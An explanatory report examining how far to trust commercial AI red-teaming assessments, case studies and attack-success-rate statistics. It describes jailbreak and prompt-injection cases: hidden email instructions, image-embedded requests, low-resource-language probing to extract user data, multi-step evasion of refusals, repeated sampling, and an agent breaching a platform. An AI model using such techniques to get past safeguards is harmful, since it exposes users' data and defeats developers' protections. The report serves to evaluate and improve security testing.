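# How Far to Trust Evidence from Commercial AI Security Assessments and Case Studies

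## The AI security testing industry and the evidence it publishes

AI security testing means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. Before launching a chatbot for its customers, a bank may pay a firm to try to persuade the chatbot to reveal other people's account details. A lab (a company that develops leading AI models) may pay the same firm to attack a new model before release. Companies that sell these tests, or related tools and advice, are called vendors. What they choose to publish is a main source of public knowledge about how AI systems fail.

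AI security testing is usually called AI red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave, as an adversary or a careless user might. Testers mainly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, which the system then follows. "Assessment" is a broader term for any paid or published test of an AI system's security or safety. Assessments reveal flaws, which are weaknesses that could cause harm, whether or not they have. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though incident databases differ on whether near misses count.

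### Who sells the tests and who buys them

Specialist startups are the most visible sellers. Alice, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years collecting an archive of harmful online material, which it now uses to attack AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and it raised $140 million in August 2026, according to *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* (Dina, 2026). HiddenLayer raised $100 million soon afterwards, mainly to develop software that protects AI systems while they run, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). Large security companies sell AI tests alongside their older products, and some also invest in the specialists. SentinelOne, a listed security company, has invested in Alice.

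Consultancies sell the same work by the engagement, and other firms sell automated platforms that clients can run themselves. In crowdsourced programmes, a company such as HackerOne invites outside hackers to look for flaws, often for a bounty on each one. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or can only run packaged jailbreak prompts.

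Labs buy tests of models, while other clients buy tests of products built on those models: customer chatbots, internal assistants, and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions). The buyer within a client firm may be the security chief, a security architect, a governance team or the purchasing department. Regulation adds to the demand. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose what adversarial testing they do. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* points out to prospective customers that the European security standard ETSI EN 304 223 calls for security testing before release and encourages the use of independent testers.

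### Where the name comes from

Appointing someone to argue or fight for the other side is an old practice. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) traces it to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military war games and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for the people who played the Soviet Union against a blue team that represented the United States.

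Computer security adopted the idea and the word. Hackers whom governments had treated as criminals in the 1980s gradually found paid work breaking into systems for the systems' owners. Some pressured software companies by posting flaws on public mailing lists. A gentler practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker about a flaw first and the public after an agreed time. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were routinely paying outsiders to report flaws.

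A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into one organisation's computer systems, and the testers report their findings to that organisation. It has a fixed scope, and the defenders usually know about it. Security professionals distinguish it from a red team, which examines staff and procedures as well as machines and often arrives unannounced to see whether anyone notices.

AI red teaming began inside the large developers. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 that looked for offensive or false output as well as security holes, and it has since published lessons from 100 products. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another, OpenAI brought in experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its models. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, members of the public looked for 21 kinds of failure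 in models from eight developers. Two months later President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities ...". The definition also mentioned controlled environments and collaboration with developers, which makes AI red teaming sound closer to a penetration test than to red teaming in the older sense.

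Some security people resent the borrowing of the term "red teaming". A more serious complaint comes from an engineer who built automated testing tools at the startup Giskard and admits to having marketed them as red teaming. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, the engineer describes a pattern "seen too many times": a firm runs a stock set of hostile prompts against a model, collects the outputs, produces a nice report and calls the job red teaming. The engineer thinks such runs are a worthwhile and cheap first step, and objects only to presenting them as the slow work of studying one system and imagining how it could go wrong. This is one person's testimony, but it goes against the engineer's own commercial interest and matches the warning signs in a buyers' guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. According to Help Net Security, those signs include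 stock jailbreak libraries presented as original work, promises of one-click testing, and scores that nobody outside the vendor can reproduce.

### One term for many activities

Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six exercises that organisations had described publicly, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the DEF CON event. They found that people were using one term for activities that differed in four ways.

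- **Purpose.** Some teams looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security. More of them looked for anything "harmful".
- **Target.** Some testers attacked the version that the public would use, while others received a version without its safety guardrails.
- **Setting.** Crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task and drifted towards whatever failures were quickest to produce. In two of the six cases, testing went on for six or seven months before release.
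- **Reporting.** The organisers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. In one of those they released the whole set of 38,961 attacks.

All six exercises uncovered problems, including some that more systematic methods had missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues considered the practice valuable but argued that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They could study only what companies had disclosed, so their survey provides little evidence about the quality of undisclosed testing.

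Since then, several bodies have worked on guidance. OWASP (2025) announced a red teaming guide in January 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) reached version 1.10 in March, and by April ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, were developing a technical specification for red teaming. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project has since added the buyers' guide, a market survey and a manual with an eight-phase method.

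Practice has changed much less. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still finds that red teaming varies widely and has few established standards. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions given to testers varied along thirteen dimensions, from length to whether they defined harm. Two tests of the same system for the same class of harm may use almost entirely different instructions. Some organisations publish their instructions in full, some withhold them for fear of misuse, and some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

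These differences affect results. The same researchers launched 22,500 attacks on five models using 45 versions of the attacker's instructions, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Most of the 228 items are research papers on automated attacks, so the review is better evidence about published methods than about what vendors do for clients. Still, in late 2026 the bare claim that a product "has been red teamed" is little more informative than it was in 2024.

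### Five kinds of evidence

What the industry learns reaches other people in five main forms.

A paid test usually produces a confidential report, which only the client and anyone the client chooses to show it to can see. Alice, for example, is publicly known to work for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, but its findings are not public. Dina reports that when Bloomberg asked Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, which models the company had tested for the labs, he declined to say, citing confidentiality.

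Anyone can read a published case study. For example, the consulting firm Milliman built an AI agent, the security company DeepKeep attacked it, and Milliman published a summary reporting that DeepKeep's testers got past a well-meant guardrail. Such accounts can give excellent detail, but readers cannot see the tests that nobody wrote up. This leaves room for selective reporting, which means choosing which findings to publish based on what they show.

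A public model ranking orders several systems by score. The score is often an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge, either a person or a program, counts as achieved. Garak, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs a fixed collection of prompts against a model and can calculate this rate. Anyone could produce a ranking by running it on several models and sorting the results. CSET examined 18 tools that can run tests directly against a model. In more than half of them, the judge could be an AI system, and CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable those judges were.

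In a threat report, a vendor or lab publicly describes attacks that it says it has observed. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations in a spying campaign. Companies normally publish the narrative but not the logs behind it.

Incident accounts come from companies, journalists, researchers and the editors of public databases, and most are publicly available. Milliman cites one from February 2026, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. The agent used SQL injection, a decades-old technique of inserting commands into a database query, so a new kind of attacker exploited a well-known flaw. Testers sometimes cause incidents themselves, as the evaluation company Irregular did in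 2026.

### Who the tester is

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own system, as Microsoft does with its red team. In second-party testing, the developer hires or invites someone else to test it, as Anthropic does with Alice. In third-party testing, someone independent of the developer tests it, such as a university group that attacks a chatbot through an ordinary paid account.

The same tester can have different relationships with different companies. DeepKeep was a second party to Milliman, whose agent it attacked, but may have had no dealings with the developer of the underlying model. These relationships can also change. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose testing tools it said more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on (eWeek, *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security*, 2026). Once such a deal closes,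 a test that Promptfoo's staff run on an OpenAI model is first-party testing, though an outsider who runs the free version of the same tool on that model is still a third party.

Second parties usually get better access than third parties but give up some freedom to publish in exchange. Large independent programmes are rare. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), they have broad support, but few people have tried to run one. The DEF CON event came close, although its organisers worked with the industry whose models they were testing.

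### Can happen, how often under test, how often in the world

One well-documented successful attack is enough to show that a failure can happen, provided that other people can check what the testers did. It does not show how often the failure occurs. Commercial testers are good at producing such existence proofs, and a vendor's financial interest does little to weaken a demonstration that anyone can repeat.

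A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure unless one knows how much time the testers had and what tools they used. CSET compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault, and counts a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works. But the vault may also stay locked because the burglars had too little time or the wrong tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review prepared for governments, also warns that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, especially when the testers had little access or few resources.

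A claim about how often a failure happens under test needs a denominator, meaning the total number of tests, uses or systems from which the failures were reported, and a description of the attacks, the settings and the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team whose new jailbreak method succeeds in 65 percent of attacks on a system, against 40 percent for an older method. The numbers are beyond dispute as a description of those attacks. The claim that the new method would also do better on other prompts is an inference from a sample, and whether it is the better method also depends on whether the success rate measures something that matters. Most model rankings encourage readers to draw both conclusions at once.

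Claims about how often a failure happens in actual use are the hardest to support. Suppose 40 percent of attacks on a company's chatbot succeed in testing, and the chatbot handles a million conversations a month. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, the company should expect 40 successful attacks a month. If one in 100 does, it should expect 4,000, even though the test result is the same. Both estimates also assume that real attackers are exactly as skilled as the testers. Only records of actual use, combined with some way to detect successful attacks, could establish how often the failure happens. Threat reports and incident accounts are valuable because they show that failures happen outside tests, but they seldom include the totals needed to calculate a rate. Ten published incidents might be all that occurred across a thousand systems, or a small fraction of those that occurred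 across a million.

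## From contract to finding: how a paid assessment is carried out

In the earlier example, a bank hires a vendor to attack its chatbot before launch. The two sign a contract, the vendor tests the system and drafts a report, the bank comments on the draft, and the vendor may return to check the repairs. At each step, someone makes a choice that affects what the testers find or how much a reader can conclude from it.

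### Scope and access

The contract specifies which systems the testers may attack and which failures they should look for. The vendor advises on this scope, but the bank decides it, since only the bank can authorise an attack on its own systems. If the bank orders a test of the language model alone, the testers can learn whether the model will help a customer launder money, but not whether the chatbot will reveal someone else's balance, because the model alone has no connection to any accounts.

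Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, found a flaw that a test of the model alone would have missed. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes a financial technology company that had added a language model to its fraud detection system. Testers used crafted prompts to get the model to reveal snippets of customers' personal data and the names of tables in the database behind it. Testing the model alone can also exaggerate the danger, since a product's filters may block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a consultant's guide, recommends that the scope name whatever it leaves out, so that nobody mistakes an untested part for a safe one.

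The client also chooses what the testers receive, which may be an ordinary user account, the source code, or an unfinished version of the system. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots from training) as well as the final launch candidates. A flaw in a checkpoint may be gone by release, and later training can introduce new ones.

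Labs sometimes weaken a model's safeguards on purpose. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some cybersecurity tests do this to measure what a model is capable of, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". A successful attack in such a test shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. Measuring how hard it is to get past them requires a separate test.

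### Time, people and tools

The client's budget largely determines how long the testers can keep trying. In another of Cobalt's cases, a tool for analysing financial data refused a tester's direct requests for restricted information. The tester then got the tool to reveal it through a series of intermediate steps. If the budget had run out after the first refusals, the tester would have reported that the restriction worked.

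The vendor usually decides how much of the work to automate, within what the client will pay. Garak runs a fixed set of prompts, while harnesses such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, run whatever tests the team writes. CSET points out that a fixed set cannot adapt to the system's answers. The tester got past the financial tool's refusals by adapting to its answers. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by a manager of penetration testers, describes a team that had checked its chatbot against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions with a simple variation that the team's automated tests did not include. NVISO does not name the team, so the story is an illustration that outsiders cannot check.

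*Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey on the same point, in which Cobalt asked 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees about automated penetration testing. It found that 78% of security teams had known automated scanners to miss a critical flaw, and that support for fully automated testing had fallen from 29% to 9% in a year. Cobalt sells testing led by people, so it has a commercial interest in these results. A bigger problem is that a team counts towards the 78% even if it has seen only one miss in years of scanning. Showing which method misses more would require the same figure for human testers.

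Automation is better at repetition. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a program can send that prompt a thousand times to estimate how often it works, which few clients would pay a person to do.

### From raw result to retest

The testers next rate how serious each finding is, and for AI systems the rating depends heavily on context. Cobalt's testers got an AI tutor to discuss human reproduction and reported this as a safety problem because of the students' age. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot might not consider it a flaw. RockCyber advises clients to decide before testing how severe a finding must be to block a release. A client who waits for the findings will be tempted to choose a threshold that keeps the launch on schedule.

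Then the client reviews the draft, which is useful because testers make mistakes. For example, they may mistake data that the client publishes on its website for confidential data. But the client can also press for a lower rating or gentler wording, and a vendor that hopes for more work has a reason to agree. Labs also review what outsiders publish. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI offers to support assessors in publishing their work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". Readers of the final version do not see the draft, so they cannot tell whether a change corrected an error or softened a finding to satisfy the client.

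If the client shares the final report, its value to other readers depends on how much the testers recorded. Readers cannot check a success rate without the full log of prompts and responses. RockCyber wants each finding to include, at a minimum, the exact input, the full output, the system's version and settings, the kind of access the testers had and the type of harm. A screenshot of one bad answer is much weaker evidence because an engineer cannot use it to reproduce the failure or confirm a repair.

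The client usually decides whether there is a retest. Repeating the attack once is often enough to check a repair in ordinary software, but not in a language model, where the same attack may work only some of the time. If an attack works one time in five, a tester who tries it once after the repair has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, even if the bank has changed nothing. The chance that every attempt fails drops to about 11% with ten independent attempts (0.8 to the tenth power) and about 1% with twenty. NVISO notes that testers can reduce the randomness by fixing certain settings, but the model may still break its rules or be manipulated. The bank may also have blocked only the exact wording in the report, so a good retest includes variations on the attack.

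### Microsoft's account of 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of how such testing works across many systems. Its writers all worked at Microsoft and drew on the work of the company's own AI red team, so the testing was first-party, with no outside client. Between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Some were bare models, and others were assistants, plugins and applications built on models. The red team only looks for problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

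The team describes every attack with the same five categories, which it calls an ontology. The paper's example is an assistant that summarises email:

- The *system* is the whole product under test, here the email assistant.
- The *actor* is the person whom the testers imitate, here a scammer.
- The *tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps. Here the scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link.
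- The *weakness* is what makes the attack possible. Language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from text that they are merely supposed to process.
- The *impact* is the resulting harm, such as stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

The team imitates hostile actors as well as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. It thinks harmful output is probably worse when nobody was trying to provoke it.

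The paper's eight lessons are mostly about where testers should look. The first is to begin with the possible impact and work backwards to the attack. A system that summarises patient records needs different tests from one that helps with fiction, even if both use the same model. Testers can also skip attacks that only work on more capable models. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding text, will not follow instructions written in it.

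The second lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which calculate a hostile input from the model's internal workings and typically require full access to the model. Real attackers seldom have that access, but they can combine simpler techniques. In one operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data.

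The third lesson is that red teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on harms already defined, whereas a red team can find new ones. The fourth and fifth lessons are about labour. The team built an automated tool, PyRIT, because it had too many products to test by hand, but it still needs people. A language model can judge whether a response contains hate speech but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team has brought in specialists in those fields.

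The sixth lesson is that harmful content is common but hard to measure. After finding a prompt that produces it, testers may not know how likely the prompt is to work again or why it worked, and people may disagree about whether the output is harmful. The seventh is that AI products have the old security flaws as well as new ones. The last is that securing AI systems is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Defenders can therefore only make attacks harder, through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

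The five case studies vary in the strength of their evidence. The strongest concerns an application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used software component. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The paper names the component, the type of flaw and the repair. In the second case, a model that accepted both pictures and text usually refused text requests for illegal content, but often complied when the same kind of request was written across an image. This clearly shows that the weakness exists, but the paper describes its frequency only as "usually" and "often".

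The other three mainly show how the team works. In one, the testers jailbroke a model, gave it instructions on persuasion and connected it to speech software to make an automated telephone scammer. They showed that someone could build such a system, but they do not report that it persuaded anyone. In another, they posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm, but the paper does not report how the chatbot replied. In the last, they tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss". They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. They could have calculated a rate from those labels, but the paper prints four "representative" images and no counts.

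The whole paper has the same gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no failure rates, do not describe the attacks that failed, and do not explain how they chose five cases from more than 80 operations. They leave most of the products anonymous, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The paper therefore cannot show how often Microsoft's products fail, or whether they are safer than a competitor's. Even the claim that simple attacks do as well as gradient-based ones is based on the team's experience, with no count of how often it tried both.

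The paper is still good evidence that these kinds of failure occur in real products, and that testers who look only at the model will miss some of them. Some of its general conclusions also go against Microsoft's commercial interest. For example, Microsoft sells AI assistants, but it published its staff's view that anyone who gives a model untrusted text must assume the model can output anything, including private information in that text.

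### OWASP's advice to buyers

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published on 4 February 2026, gives clients a checklist for judging an outside firm's work in advance. It treats simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, separately from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools or work in groups.

According to Help Net Security, a strong vendor holds long conversations with the system instead of sending single prompts, and designs client-specific tests that turn up something new. It can test systems that remember earlier sessions, where an attacker may plant an instruction that takes effect later. It has a person verify every high-severity finding, and explains in its report what each technical failure would mean for the client's business. It also keeps logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack,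 which would solve part of the retest problem.

Besides the stock prompts and unreproducible scores, OWASP's warning signs include promises of complete coverage and tests that examine only what the model says. An agent may refuse a request in conversation but carry out the same request when it appears in a document, so testers have to watch which tools the agent uses. OWASP therefore suggests measuring how often an agent makes unsafe tool calls, as well as how often jailbreaks succeed. It also tells buyers to ask how long the vendor keeps their data and whether other model providers will receive it.

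The German testing firm usd (2026), in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”*, found the guide solid but limited. It argues that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and divides simple from advanced systems too coarsely, since a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. It also considers testing only the AI part too narrow, because the product includes a website, a database and other components. These objections favour the broad, expert-led tests that usd sells, but the last one has independent support. Microsoft's video flaw did not involve a model, and the most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024 was SQL injection, at 19.4% of findings, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection.

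### What the pooled statistics describe

Some penetration-testing firms publish combined results from their clients, which come closer than any case study to showing how often testers find problems. Cobalt gives its records, with client details removed, to a research firm for analysis, and the results appear in the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). CyberCX (2026), an Australian firm owned by Accenture, reports on its own tests. *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives figures from a third firm, BreachLock.

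| Firm | Result for AI tests | What the percentage counts | All tests in the dataset, AI and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 32% high risk, against 12% across all tests | Findings | Over 16,500 tests, five years |
| CyberCX | 50% had a severe finding, almost double the share for web applications | Tests | Over 7,500 engagements, three years |
| BreachLock | 100% had a flaw of a type on OWASP's list for language models; 28% had prompt injection | Applications | 4,970 tests |

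These percentages measure different things. If a test of a website finds 25 flaws and a test of a chatbot finds nine, and three are serious in each case, the serious share is 12% for the website and 33% for the chatbot, even though both have the same number of serious flaws. Cobalt's figure could therefore mean that AI systems have more serious flaws, or that testers record fewer minor ones. Cobalt nonetheless writes in *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) that high-risk findings in these applications are "surfacing at 2.7x the rate of traditional software", which does not follow from its figure. CyberCX's figure is better evidence that AI applications are less secure, because it counts tests rather than flaws. BreachLock's 100% is less alarming than it looks, because it includes flaws of any severity.

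Each firm's data come from its own customers. They may be more careful than most companies, since they paid for a test, or they may have submitted the systems that worried them most. Cobalt's and CyberCX's announcements and Lagonsin's article all omit the number of AI tests, so a reader cannot tell whether "half" means five out of ten or 500 out of 1,000. Accounts also differ on the size of Cobalt's full dataset. The Cyentia Institute counts nearly 3,000 organisations, the press release more than 2,700, and the "takeaways" article over 1,500 customers.

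The share was also 32% in both 2025 and 2026, which Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) presents as proof that the high figure does not come from the novelty of the technology. But the 2025 edition used AI tests from 2022 to early 2025, and the 2026 edition draws on five years of data. If the 2026 figure pools those years, many of the same tests count toward both figures, and we should expect some stability.

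The figures on repairs need similar care. Cobalt's customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, up from 21% in the previous edition, compared with 77% for APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). The typical time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt attributes this to customers moving on from easy repairs to harder ones. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if customers had simply become slower.

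Customer carelessness explains at most part of the low share. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief attributes it largely to flaws inside the models, which customers often cannot repair themselves. A bank that rents a model from a lab can limit the data that the model can reach, but it cannot retrain the model. Some of the open findings in Cobalt's records therefore can only be fixed by the model's developer, which did not sign the testing contract and may never have seen the report.

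## What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the most common metric in AI red teaming. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on the subject and found the rate in 66 of them. Vendors use it to rank models, and labs report it in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and the tests they ran on it.

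An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that testers achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Testers often make several attempts at one goal, such as getting a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, so the two figures can differ widely.

Suppose a vendor has 200 goals and makes ten attempts at each. The judge marks 60 of the 2,000 responses as successes, spread across 30 of the goals. The vendor could truthfully report a success rate of 15% (30 of 200 goals) or 3% (60 of 2,000 responses).

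### When two rates are comparable

Any claim that goes beyond the attacks tested is an inference from a sample, so Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a drug trial's survival rate estimates how future patients will fare. They argue that two rates are comparable if the rates meet two conditions.

One condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, and Chouldechova and colleagues found similar comparisons in well-known papers on jailbreaks. To avoid them, testers have to specify which responses count as success, what population of goals their list represents, and the attack conditions, including the attacker's access and resources. Many papers defined the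 success rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out its calculation.

The other condition is measurement validity, meaning each test must measure its underlying probability accurately. Using the same test on both systems does not guarantee this, because a judge may misread one system's answers more often than the other's. Identical tests are also not always necessary. A company that sells a chatbot in Canada needs different prompts to test it in English and in French, but it can compare the results if both tests define a harmful answer the same way.

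### The number of attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Here (1 − p)^K is the chance that all K attempts fail. If p = 0.01, an attacker who makes 392 attempts, with no more skill than one who makes a single attempt, has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, of succeeding at least once.

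Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which the inventors of a new jailbreak method reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established method on the same model. For the new method, the inventors had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and given the judge only the most promising one. The older method's rate was based on a single final response to each request. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and nobody can tell from them which method is better.

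Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated attempts succeed without a jailbreak. They put 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older and relatively cautious model from Meta, and generated 50 responses to each, using settings that made the responses vary widely. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies did not use exactly the same judge, so the five-point gap means little. The result suggests that repetition can account for much of a sophisticated method's score.

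The success rate also depends on how a tester combines results from different attacks. Suppose one attack achieves half the goals and a second achieves the other half. A tester who counts a goal whenever either attack works will report 100%, while one who reports the best single attack will report 50%. Researchers have published both kinds of figure under the name "Top-1".

### Repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5

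The formula assumes that every attempt at every goal has the same chance of success, which is seldom true. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections and measured the attack success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic's system card for the model shows the results as bar charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the values as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. The table compares these rates with two calculations.

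| Attempts | Gray Swan's result | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance | If 37% of goals were impossible and attempts at the rest had a 7.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual rate was much lower, which means the attempts were not independent. Ten failures are a sign that the goal is hard, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

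The last column shows that a simple mixture of possible and impossible goals would produce almost exactly Gray Swan's figures, but other mixtures would fit too. Some goals may be very hard rather than impossible, in which case the rate would keep rising after 100 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier research on repeated jailbreak attempts in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, that factor is about 2.8 between one and ten attempts and 2.4 between ten and 100. The pattern holds only roughly, so it is a poor basis for predicting the rate after 1,000 attempts.

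The average chance that a single attempt succeeds can stay the same while the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts changes a great deal. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran an older model under 49 settings, single attempts succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of them. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the responses more varied, because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success on each attempt to a small one.

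Readers also need to know which test a figure came from. VentureBeat reported the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results, but according to the system card they come from a benchmark of agents using tools. The card's coding test used Shade, an automated Gray Swan attacker that adapts to the model's responses. When the model used extended thinking (working through a problem before answering), Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

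VentureBeat's comparison table then gives 4.7% for one attempt and 0% for 200. The 0% comes from yet another test, where the model operated a computer. If a test counts the goals achieved at least once, its rate cannot fall with more attempts, so the two figures could not have come from the same test.

### The judge

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the score will on average be:

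expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The first system scores 0.60 if the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The second scores 0.46 if the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures. A ranking would put the second system 14 points ahead even though the two are equally safe.

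False positives distort an attack success rate most when the system is hard to break. Suppose 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge identifies 90% of those successes but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. The expected score is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the counted successes are mistakes. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, a system that never produces a harmful response will score about 40% after 50 attempts at each goal.

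Several experiments show that real judges differ enough to matter. Wan and colleagues took 1,040 responses from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave them all to eight automated judges from the research literature. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand. By the hand labels, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the judges also found almost no difference. The remaining two disagreed about which model was weaker:

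- The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, mostly because it missed successful requests for misinformation. This gap could be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.
- OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It sees only the response, and it had flagged 32 refusals from Llama 3, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons.

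Even with a single judge, the attack success rate depends on the threshold for success. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The hand labels come from one person, so they are a fallible reference point, but the disagreement between the judges does not depend on them.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a far larger gap. They tried one kind of attack on three models, with 50 requests to each. A judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%). An AI judge that also considered how specific and convincing each answer was found only four (2.7%). On one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed merely restated the request, so those attacks had plainly not succeeded. The researchers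 did not check the AI judge against human labels, so the 2.7% figure may also be wrong.

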